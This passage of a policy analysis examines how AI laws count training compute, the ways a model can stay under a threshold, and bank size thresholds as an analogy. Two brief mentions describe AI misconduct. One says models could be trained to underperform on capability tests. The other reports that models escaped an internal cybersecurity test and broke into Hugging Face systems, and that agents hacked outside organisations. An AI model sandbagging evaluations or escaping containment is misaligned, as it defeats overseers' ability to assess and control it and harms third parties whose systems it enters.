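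None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues, who call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. If one passes in that form, states could still lower a compute threshold or restore the rule on distilled models. Several definitions would then be in force at once, and a developer with a model near one of the thresholds would have to check it against each definition.

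## Technical analysis: how training compute is counted and how a count can be lowered

Developers estimate training compute, and the laws leave them some choice about how to do it. If a model is close to a threshold, those choices can determine which side it falls on.

### From chips to a total

The European Commission (2025) describes two methods in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. One of them needs only facts about the hardware:

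training compute = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

"Operations per second" here means a chip's rated top speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips often wait for data from memory or from each other.

Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations a second, at 35% utilisation. Together the chips perform 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in about 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days. A count based on the chips' rated speed would be nearly three times as high. If the developer stopped after 20 days, it would have performed about 6 × 10^25 operations, well under California's threshold of 10^26, but the count at rated speed would be 1.7 × 10^26.

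The Commission's formula includes utilisation, so developers can't count at rated speed, but they still have to measure or assume a value for it. The Commission assumed 50% in its examples. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute behind published models, assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training, the large run that gives a model its general abilities. One of the Commission's examples is an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours. Its training compute is 1.1 × 10^23 at 50% utilisation, just above the EU's indicator for a general-purpose model, but would be 7.6 × 10^22 at 35%, below the indicator.

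The other method counts operations from the model's design. For a typical language model, the total is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Reading a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 10^26 operations. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has enough information, since hardware estimates usually require more assumptions.

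Even this method depends on a convention. Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition as one combined instruction, which Epoch AI counts as two operations to match how manufacturers report chip speed. A developer who counted it as one would report 5 × 10^25 operations for a model that Epoch AI would put at 10^26. California's statute refers to "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying how to count a combined instruction, though a court would probably follow the industry's usual practice.

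The Commission accepts any method if the provider believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 in good faith could therefore have a true total slightly above 10^25. The provider must document its assumptions and keep monitoring its compute after the first estimate.

Regulators have few ways to check these figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that all the regimes it examined relied on developers' own numbers, and that none had an independent technical way to verify them or to detect undisclosed training runs. The EU's main safeguard is the threat of penalties, which the Commission has been able to impose on providers since 2 August 2026 (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026).

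### Which operations belong in the total

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. It therefore mattered little whether a rule counted anything else. Developers now also rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data (training material written by another model) and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from scores. The rules for counting these stages therefore matter much more now.

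The EU's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out compute for safety tests, failed experiments, training a reward model (which scores another model's answers) and generating publicly accessible data.

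California's list, in the statute reproduced by Counsel Stack, is shorter and does not mention synthetic data.

Suppose a model with a trillion parameters writes ten trillion tokens of training data for another model. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating the data takes 2 × 10^25 operations. If the developer generates ten times as much and discards nine tenths, the total is 2 × 10^26, which is twice California's threshold before the new model's own training has begun. The EU would count all of this compute, but in California the developer could argue that none of it was part of the "original training run". The EU has an exception for public data, so the developer could also remove this compute from its EU count by publishing the whole dataset, though competitors could then use it too.

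Some activities are on neither of the Commission's lists. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a new family of models, applies the EU's hardware formula stage by stage. During reinforcement learning, 32 extra chips ran a separate model that scored the answers, and the developers counted those chips separately. The guidelines exempt the compute used to *train* a reward model but do not mention the compute used to run one. Counting it fits the general rule better, but another developer could reasonably have left it out.

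*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes a much broader count, covering all the compute a project used except existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. According to Epoch AI, final training runs are a minority of companies' research and development compute, so this rule could easily double a model's total. The safety exception would reward developers for describing ordinary training as safety work. The EU avoids that problem by counting any compute that directly updates the model's parameters, whatever its purpose.

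### Four routes to a lower count

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) analyses four techniques that could keep a capable model under a compute threshold: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, expanding a smaller one, and using more compute when the model answers. It proposes a counting rule for each. The paper was written before California passed SB 53 and the Commission published its guidelines, which have since closed some of the gaps.

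The table applies the EU and California rules to six invented models.

| Model | EU count | California count |
|---|---|---|
| Base of 8 × 10^25, with 3 × 10^25 of later training by the same company | 1.1 × 10^26: presumed systemic risk | 1.1 × 10^26: frontier model |
| The same base, with the later training done by an unrelated company | Later training exceeds a third of the original, so the second company becomes a provider: presumed systemic risk | Over the threshold only if the two runs are added, and neither company has used 10^26 itself |
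| Student trained with 2 × 10^25 on the outputs of a 3 × 10^26 model | At least 2 × 10^25: presumed systemic risk | 2 × 10^25: not covered |
| Three separately trained models of 5 × 10^24 each, merged into one | 1.5 × 10^25: presumed systemic risk | At most 1.5 × 10^25: not covered |
| Small model of 10^25, enlarged and trained with 5 × 10^25 more | 6 × 10^25: presumed systemic risk | 6 × 10^25: not covered |
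| Model of 5 × 10^24 that spends 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer | 5 × 10^24: no presumption, though the Commission could designate it | 5 × 10^24: not covered |

**Fine-tuning.** A developer could train a model to just under a threshold, then continue training it in a separate run and call the second run fine-tuning. The 2023 US executive order did not specify whether to add the compute from the two runs. Of the four routes, this is most like rewording a patent claim, because the developer could get much the same model by changing only how it describes the training.

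Cumulative counting closes this gap when one company does all the work. The Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of that model's lifecycle, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the state's threshold as cumulative. Under the rule that Heim and Koessler recommended, which counts only pre-training, the first model in the table would stay at 8 × 10^25 and fall outside California's law. The same model would also have fallen outside California's vetoed SB 1047, which, according to a California Assembly analysis, counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already covered.

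California's law is less clear when two companies share the work. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. A literal reading leaves out both companies in the table's second example. The statute adds up the revenue of affiliated companies when it identifies large developers, but has no matching rule for compute. Two subsidiaries of one parent could therefore argue that neither is a frontier developer, though a court might well treat them as a single developer.

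Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They derive this figure from a scaling law in which prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Error varies by about 1% between otherwise similar runs, so they look for a 2% reduction to be confident that the model has improved. That takes 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%. Ordinary users would fall below this cutoff, since fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much compute as pre-training. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024.

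The 15% rule measures average improvement, so it can miss large gains on particular tasks. In a footnote, Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% as much compute as its pre-training used. A regulator applying their rule would not count that compute.

**Reuse.** Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher", with two similar reinforcement learning techniques, kickstarting and reincarnation. They estimate that reuse can cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by up to tenfold. They suggest covering every student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10^25 operations in the US.

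A tenfold saving is probably too high an estimate for language models. Some of the examples cited for it show only that the student was smaller than its teacher, and smaller models are often weaker. In comparisons of distilled and ordinary language models with equal performance, the distilled ones needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. Dividing California's threshold by 2.5 would lower it to 4 × 10^25 operations, and the student in the table would still fall below it. The evidence for tenfold savings is better in reinforcement learning, where a kickstarted model matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps.

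The EU guidelines expressly exclude the compute used to train a teacher model from a student model's count. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law firm commentary, interprets them as giving a distilled version the larger model's compute. The commentary may be relying on the rule that a provider's later development of a model belongs to the same model. That rule and the exclusion are compatible if a compressed version counts as the original model, while a student that starts with its own large pre-training run counts as a new one. The guidelines do not make this distinction explicitly, so a provider could argue for whichever reading suits it.

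A developer could also keep the teacher off the European market and sell only a student trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Harned raises this possibility in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* but doubts that it would work, because the EU can also classify a model by its capabilities. The guidelines may also prevent this, because they treat a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". Training a commercial student on the teacher's outputs arguably fits that description, although the Commission's examples do not include this case.

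California has no rule about teacher models, and New York has dropped the one it had. If one company makes both models in the table's third example, it has duties for the teacher but not for the student. If a different company makes the student using answers from the teacher, obtained through a paid service, that company has no duties under California's law.

**Expansion.** Developers can add new parameters to a trained model and continue training, so the larger model starts with some of the smaller one's knowledge. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments in which this took 20% to 76% less compute than training from scratch. Most of the models were small by current standards, so the saving for a frontier developer is uncertain.

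Adding the runs together prevents a developer from hiding the compute spent on the smaller model. Under the EU guidelines, the compute used to train reused weights counts toward the new model's total, and the same rule covers merged models. But the total does not reflect the compute saved by enlarging a model instead of training one from scratch. At a 50% saving, the enlarged model in the table would match one trained from scratch with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but its total would be half that. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the US threshold to 5 × 10^25 for expanded models, or to 2 × 10^25 to allow for the largest savings.

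This adjustment replaces a count with an estimate of how much compute the developer would have needed if it had worked differently. Engineers could disagree about that estimate, much as lawyers disagree about whether a patent claim adds "significantly more". The adjustment would also lower the threshold for a developer that halved its compute through expansion, but not for one that halved it with a better training algorithm.

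**Inference.** A developer can also improve a model's answers by having it reason for longer, or by generating many attempts and selecting the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer can make up for using about 99% less compute in training. Beyond that, the gains usually level off, except in mathematics and coding. By their estimate, the last model in the table could perform like one trained with up to 5 × 10^26 operations.

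*Beyond Training* singles out the reasoning a model does for its users because it requires no extra training compute, so a training threshold does not count it. The EU does count the inference used to create private training data. But the AI Act's preamble refers to activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment", which appears to exclude reasoning done for users. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, thinks the Act's wording about cumulative compute would have to be "stretched quite far" to cover it.

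Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. But that amount can change with every request. A model could fall below the threshold on a setting that uses little inference and exceed it on one that uses more. If users choose the setting, the developer cannot know the model's legal status in advance.

Cost limits this route because the developer pays for the extra compute on every answer. In Pistillo and Villalobos's example, an ordinary request to a model trained with 10^24 operations takes about 10^11 operations, and a request that uses the extra compute takes 10^14. If this saves 10^26 operations in training, about a trillion requests would use up the saving. A very popular chatbot could reach that number, but a company working on a few million hard problems would not come close, so cost is a weak restraint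 on a small group that wants to use a powerful model for a few demanding tasks.

Several models can also work together without having their weights merged. Harned describes an experiment in which six openly available language models, each given the others' answers, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o on an automated chat test. A rule about merged models would not apply to them, and each model's training compute would be counted separately. Caputo notes that the EU Act regulates "models" and not "systems", which is a poor fit when the ability comes from a combination of models.

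### Why the EU has fewer gaps for now

The EU catches five of the six models in the table mostly because its threshold is ten times lower, and partly because its counting rules are more detailed. At a threshold of 10^26, the student, the merged model and the enlarged model would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, unless generating the student's private training data had taken enough compute to make up the difference.

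The Commission may well raise the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Raising it would spare developers whose models are no longer near the frontier. It would also make the exclusion of teacher models' compute far more important, since distillation could then keep many more capable models below the threshold.

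The Commission could still designate such models, but it would have to find them first. California's legislature left this problem for later, finding that models behind the frontier may eventually pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025).

### The objection that compute history overstates risk

Closing these gaps could burden developers whose models are not especially dangerous. Fine-tuning usually adjusts how a model uses its existing abilities without adding general ones, according to research that Pistillo and Villalobos cite. A small firm that lightly adapted an open frontier model could then count as a frontier developer, even though its version is no more capable than the original, which anyone can download.

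Distillation raises the same issue. Someone could use 10^21 operations to train a tiny student model on a frontier model's answers, and the student would be far weaker than its teacher. A rule that covered every student of a large teacher would include this model too. New York's original rule avoided this with its $5 million cost floor.

Cumulative counting can also count the same work twice. Suppose a company trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 operations, makes two lightly fine-tuned versions and merges them. Adding the total compute behind each version gives just over 1.6 × 10^25 operations, above the EU threshold, although the company performed only slightly more than 8 × 10^24. The guidelines do not specify whether to count the shared base once. Counting it once is the sensible reading, since the threshold is meant to measure the compute that went into the model.

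But a small amount of added compute can matter a great deal for one dangerous task. Pistillo and Villalobos's own data show that fine-tuning can greatly improve performance in narrow fields such as mathematics. A modified model could become much better at helping with cyberattacks while its compute total barely changed. Compute history can therefore overstate a derivative model's general ability while missing a specific danger.

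The EU deals with the first problem by letting a provider contest the presumption. The provider must supply the evidence, such as benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on safeguards it has added, because the Commission treats those as managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. The procedure is demanding for a small company, but the one-third rule means that most companies that modify someone else's model do not need it.

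If regulators tested a model's abilities directly, it would matter much less which models it was derived from. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from an industry body, describes compute as a stand-in until better measures mature. Under a capability test, a distilled model and one trained from scratch would be treated alike if they performed equally well. But regulators would have to agree on the tests, and developers could train their models to do badly on them.

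## What has been observed since the AI thresholds were set

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations when, as Maldonado points out, no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, was the first to reach it. Three states have since copied the figure into law. The number of models above the threshold is growing, but some very capable models have probably needed much less computation.

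### How many models the thresholds cover

The best public counts come from Epoch AI, which by mid-2025 had identified 33 models that probably reached the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations. Its researchers reviewed the releases of seven companies with enough chips to train at that scale, then searched benchmark leaderboards and popular downloads for strong models from other developers. If a developer had disclosed a model's size and data, or its chips and training time, they calculated the compute from those. Otherwise they usually estimated it by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they knew.

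When tested on models with known training compute, the benchmark method's estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 from its scores, which put it on the wrong side of the EU threshold of 10^25. Of the 25 models on the list with a numerical estimate, 12 are within a factor of 2.2 of the threshold, although four of those 12 estimates rest on better data. Epoch AI also could not rule out that another 22 models exceeded the threshold, so the true number above it may have been well below the 33 listed or as high as 55.

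The benchmark method also assumes a fairly stable link between compute and ability. If a developer gets the same scores with less training compute, the method overestimates how much was used. Epoch AI therefore did not use it for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. It listed those without a compute estimate, judging by their abilities and the chips their developers had.

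The legal duties fall on developers, and the 33 models came from only 12 of them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models.

Only two models on the list have an estimate above 10^26: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI thinks the true figure for Claude Opus 4 could be from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may be below California's threshold.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how the category will grow. It projects each year's largest training run from spending, chip prices and the length of training runs, assumes that the year's other models are distributed below it as they have been since 2010, and counts how many exceed the threshold. The main forecast continues past trends, while the low and high ones assume that investment stalls or booms. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre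 for the Governance of AI, makes a similar forecast for the EU threshold.

| Date | Threshold | Models above it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 10^25 | 33, and possibly 22 more | Epoch AI, list |
| Mid-2025 | 10^26 | 2 with estimates, one of them doubtful | Epoch AI, list |
| Start of 2027 | 10^26 | About 30 (low 10, high 80) | Epoch AI, forecast |
| End of 2028 | 10^25 | 103 to 306 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
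| Start of 2030 | 10^26 | 235 (low 61, high 528) | Epoch AI, forecast |

Epoch AI's forecasts probably understate the number of models a regulator would face once a threshold is far behind the frontier. They include only models that Epoch AI considers notable, for example because they set a record or many people use them. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 operations but considered only 156 of them notable. It also counts a base model and its later versions as one model, but a law might treat them separately.

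The forecast of 30 may be hard to check, even though the start of 2027 is less than a month away. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run, barely larger than Grok 3's. In the same summary, Epoch AI estimated that training compute had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run should have been about 13 times the size of Grok 3's by September 2026.

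Developers probably publish too little for outsiders to estimate the newer training runs, though the largest runs may instead have stopped growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, growing fourfold a year. Much of that pays for answering users, so it does not prove that training runs grew as fast, but it makes a long pause in training unlikely.

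Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. A law using this definition would avoid the growth problem because it would not spread to hundreds of models at once. But a developer would need to know its rivals' compute to work out its own legal status, and rivals increasingly keep those figures secret.

### More capability from less training

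OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed its predecessor GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it very likely did so with less training compute. Every earlier GPT model had used more compute than the one before it.

Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stage that now consists largely of reinforcement learning. New techniques then made extra post-training so productive that developers could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. For example, a model that would once have taken 2 × 10^26 operations of pre-training and 2 × 10^24 of post-training might now take 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24, or 2.2 × 10^25 in all. It would no longer meet California's definition of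 a frontier model but would still exceed the EU's threshold.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-5 crossed that threshold. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, but an error of the usual size could mean the true figure is 1.4 × 10^26.

OpenAI's reasons seem to have been commercial. Epoch AI argues that competition rushed the company, which lacked the experiments, time and data it needed to scale up post-training on a model as large as GPT-4.5. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

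The dates also suggest that OpenAI was not deliberately avoiding a US threshold. When GPT-5 came out, no US law with a 10^26 threshold was in force, because President Trump had revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and California did not pass SB 53 until September. Even so, OpenAI's cost-cutting could have limited the reach of such a law as deliberate avoidance would.

Caputo had warned of roughly this in early 2025, arguing that laws built around large pre-training runs would lose their target if progress came from elsewhere. But the effect could partly reverse. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training in the example above would grow from 2 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^25 operations in about six and a half months, bringing the total back to 10^26. Epoch AI did not expect such growth to last much more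 than a year, but it did expect GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

Compute used for reinforcement learning counts towards the legal totals, but compute used to answer users (inference) does not. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. In 2024 research and development had taken a larger share, most of which went to experiments instead of final training runs. If experiments still took most of the research and development compute in 2025, less than a quarter of the compute OpenAI used that year counted towards the thresholds.

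By the same estimates, 10^26 operations is now a small amount of computing for the largest companies. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had the use of computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so at 35% utilisation that many would reach 10^26 in under two days. No developer could run a single training job across every chip it uses, but a company of this size has enough computing power to cross the threshold.

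Running AI models is also becoming more efficient. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Cost is the main limit on replacing training with longer reasoning, and these figures suggest that limit is weakening.

Some Chinese developers have produced strong models far below every threshold. DeepSeek's V3, the base for its R1 reasoning model, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. V3 outperformed the original GPT-4 on standard tests using roughly a sixth of the compute. The same formula gives a similar total for Moonshot's Kimi K2.

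Chinese developers had good reasons to use less compute, because US export rules restrict the chips they can buy. They do not appear to be avoiding the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in particular, since ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu (now Z.ai) all have models above it on Epoch AI's list.

The European Commission can still designate individual models like V3 as posing systemic risk. But *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that the Commission had moved the criteria for doing so down its list of priorities for the year, according to an internal document. The power was meant to catch strong models that used little compute, and the Commission put off working out how to use it just as such models were becoming common.

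### The distillation dispute

The EU and state thresholds also don't account for much of the capability a model gains by learning from a stronger one, a process called distillation. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026).

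Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) that in July talks with the US, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique. Developers everywhere do use it, and it is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. The defence does not address how much these six companies copied or whether they broke those terms.

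The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason those models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Washington has an interest in the official's account because it supports tighter restrictions, and people close to the developers have an interest in playing down distillation.

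Lawmakers who want to close the gap would need to know which account is more accurate. If distillation explains most of the progress, a rule covering any model trained on a frontier model's outputs would apply to most of these models. New York had a version of that rule and deleted it. If the Chinese developers mainly found more efficient ways to train, such a rule would miss much of what they achieved, and only a lower threshold or a test of capability would work.

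On either account, this is the largest reported use of derivative models. The six accused companies have no corporate link to the developers of the original models, so California's rule for adding up the revenue of affiliated companies does not combine their revenue with the developers'. Their motive was to catch up cheaply, and nothing in the accusation suggests that they distilled models to stay below a legal threshold.

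Abilities also spread quickly through open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, performed as well on them as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. In its 2025 review, Epoch AI had estimated that frontier abilities are likely to become widely available within a year. If so, the extra duties on the first developer to reach a dangerous ability give regulators less than a year before others have it.

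### Has anyone arranged a model around a definition?

There appears to be no documented case of a developer training a model to just under a threshold, splitting a training run between companies, or moving a release abroad to escape an AI definition. No company appears to have publicly contested the EU's presumption of systemic risk or argued with a regulator over its compute total.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that avoidance is rare, because avoidance would leave little trace. A company that thinks its model is below California's threshold has no frontier report to publish, so the state's first filings can come only from companies that accept they are covered. EU providers send their notifications and objections to the Commission rather than publishing them. Researchers could measure the behaviour of patent applicants because the applicants left a public record of almost every rewording.

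Outside estimates are also too rough to show whether developers are trimming training runs to stay under a threshold. If they were, more models than expected would have totals just below it. But the estimates are typically off by a factor of 2.2, too much to distinguish a cluster of models at 9 × 10^24 operations from one at 1.5 × 10^25. Meta reported slightly less than 10^25 operations for Movie Gen, a video generator, but one such model could easily be a coincidence.

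Regulators may not see much more than outsiders do. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers' own criteria still partly determine what counts as "frontier", and notes that providers do not have to disclose some of the decisions behind their safety claims, such as when to stop testing. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, could not demand documents or run its own evaluations until August 2026.

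Some AI products have reached Europe late, but the evidence suggests that other laws are responsible. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports a study that attributes the slower release of language models there to data protection rules. The EU also waited months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Such a delay can only postpone any duties tied to release, because the training compute that determines a model's classification stays the same.

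That postponement matters because the first real dispute about who is covered concerns unreleased models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office.

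The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. He is a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU, and he describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 others. The Commission has not published the full list, so outsiders cannot see which companies it thinks are above the threshold.

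According to Huxiu's article, the July incident is legally awkward because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The models that escaped were still in internal testing, so a provider could argue that duties such as reporting serious incidents did not yet apply to them. By October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says it is an open question whether the Act covers escaped test models.

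*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models a company never releases may still be covered. The Commission's rule that some internal use counts as being on the market partly supports this, but the rule is harder to apply to a model that exists only in a test environment. Bastians and Herbosch think the Hugging Face incident was reportable but similar future incidents may not be.

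OpenAI and Anthropic are large enough to be covered however compute is counted, so the dispute is over the words "placed on the market", much as patent lawyers argued over "as such". If those words are read narrowly, a developer could delay its EU duties by keeping a powerful model in-house for longer. It would lose sales but would not have to change the training run.

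## Other numerical thresholds: bank size rules and chip export limits

AI laws rely mainly on a number, and lawyers can argue much less about a number than about patent terms like "abstract idea" or "as such". But companies can still arrange their business around a number. Banks and chipmakers adjusted to the numerical limits in US bank regulation and chip export rules in ways that outsiders can measure.

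### Banks that stayed just under the line

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, puts more rules on larger banks. Under the original Act, a bank with more than $10 billion in assets had to run yearly stress tests, which simulate a severe downturn, and its debit card fees to shops were capped. At $50 billion, the Act added stricter capital rules and required a yearly plan for closing the bank safely if it failed.

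If stricter rules start at $10 billion in assets, a bank that would otherwise grow to $10.4 billion has a reason to stop at $9.9 billion. If enough banks do this, there will be unusually many just below the threshold and unusually few just above it, a pattern economists call bunching. They measure it by comparing the number of banks near the threshold with a smooth curve fitted to the rest of the data. Suppose the curve predicts 20 banks between $9 billion and $10 billion and 17 between $10 billion and $11 billion. If researchers find 26 and 11, about six banks have probably stayed below the threshold to avoid the rules.

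Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, used about 40,000 quarterly observations of US banks from 2001 to 2019. They found an excess of banks at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets after Dodd-Frank, but not before. They found no excess at $20 billion or $40 billion, which trigger no rules, so a preference for round numbers can't explain the pattern.

The amount of bunching also indicates what the rules cost, since a bank will shrink only if that is cheaper than complying. Alvero and colleagues put the cost at 0.41% of yearly profits at the $10 billion line and another 0.11% at the $50 billion line, well below what banks claimed in surveys. For a $50 billion bank, the combined cost is $4.16 million a year. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Trouble with Bright Lines in Financial Regulation* attributes the whole $4.16 million to crossing $50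 billion, but by Alvero and colleagues' figures that step adds only about $0.9 million.

Banks that would prefer to be just above the threshold also lose little profit by shrinking to avoid the rules. In the study's model, the share of profits a bank loses by shrinking to the threshold is 1 − (1 + d)e^(−d), where d is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its preferred size to the threshold. A loss of 0.41% corresponds to a d of about 0.093, or a preferred size of about $11 billion. Such a bank would give up almost a tenth of its size to save 0.41% of its profits, because the last loans it makes earn it almost nothing.

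An AI developer close to a threshold may be in a similar position. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, 10% less training compute raises a model's prediction error by about 1.6%. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could make that cut to get under the US line and lose very little.

Other research also found banks reluctant to cross size thresholds. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the thresholds grew their assets and loans more slowly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022) describes banks bunching below $250 million, the size at which examiners once began to look more closely at a bank's community lending.

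Some banks instead moved quickly past the $10 billion threshold, slowing their deposit growth as they approached it and then buying other banks as they crossed it. A merger spreads the new compliance costs over more business. An AI developer facing a large fixed cost at 10^26 operations would likewise have a reason either to stop short of that threshold or to go well past it.

The way regulators measure size also affects how easily a company can avoid a threshold. The original stress test rules used a bank's average assets over four quarters, but the debit card fee cap uses its assets at the end of the year. A bank could spend most of the year above $10 billion and avoid the cap by shrinking below that amount in December.

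Companies can also stay under a threshold by dividing their business. Financial technology companies offer accounts through partner banks, and International Center for Law & Economics (2026) explains that they can keep the higher debit fees as long as no single partner exceeds $10 billion in assets. Dodd-Frank adds up the assets of a whole corporate group, but these partners are separate companies, so their assets are not combined.

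### Moving the line

In 2018 Congress raised the $50 billion line to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve keep some of the rules for banks above $100 billion. It also raised the line for the stress tests banks run themselves from $10 billion to $250 billion, but left the line for the cap on debit card fees at $10 billion. Alvero and colleagues found that bunching then fell sharply, further evidence that the rules had caused it. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets shortly before it failed in March 2023, so the stricter rules no longer automatically applied to it. Those rules might not have saved it.

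Congress moved the other lines after eight years, but in 16 years it has not adjusted the debit card line, even for inflation or economic growth. That line covered about 80 institutions in 2010 and now covers roughly 130, because banks grew while the text and its interpretation stayed the same.

### Why bunching would be hard to see among AI models

Only a few dozen models are near any AI threshold. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 models above 10^25 FLOP, and 12 of them are within a factor of 2.2 of that threshold. If models were about as densely spaced just below it, one or two would fall between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP by chance. Researchers would need to find about five there, roughly three times the expected number, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

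They would also need accurate totals, which outside estimates do not provide.

The bank study covered only about 530 banks in a typical quarter, but it had repeated observations of the same banks, asset figures from official reports, and nearly ten years of data from before the law. Each AI model has only one compute total. The smooth curve would also be hard to draw for AI models, because developers train much larger ones every year.

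### Chips built to fit under the limit

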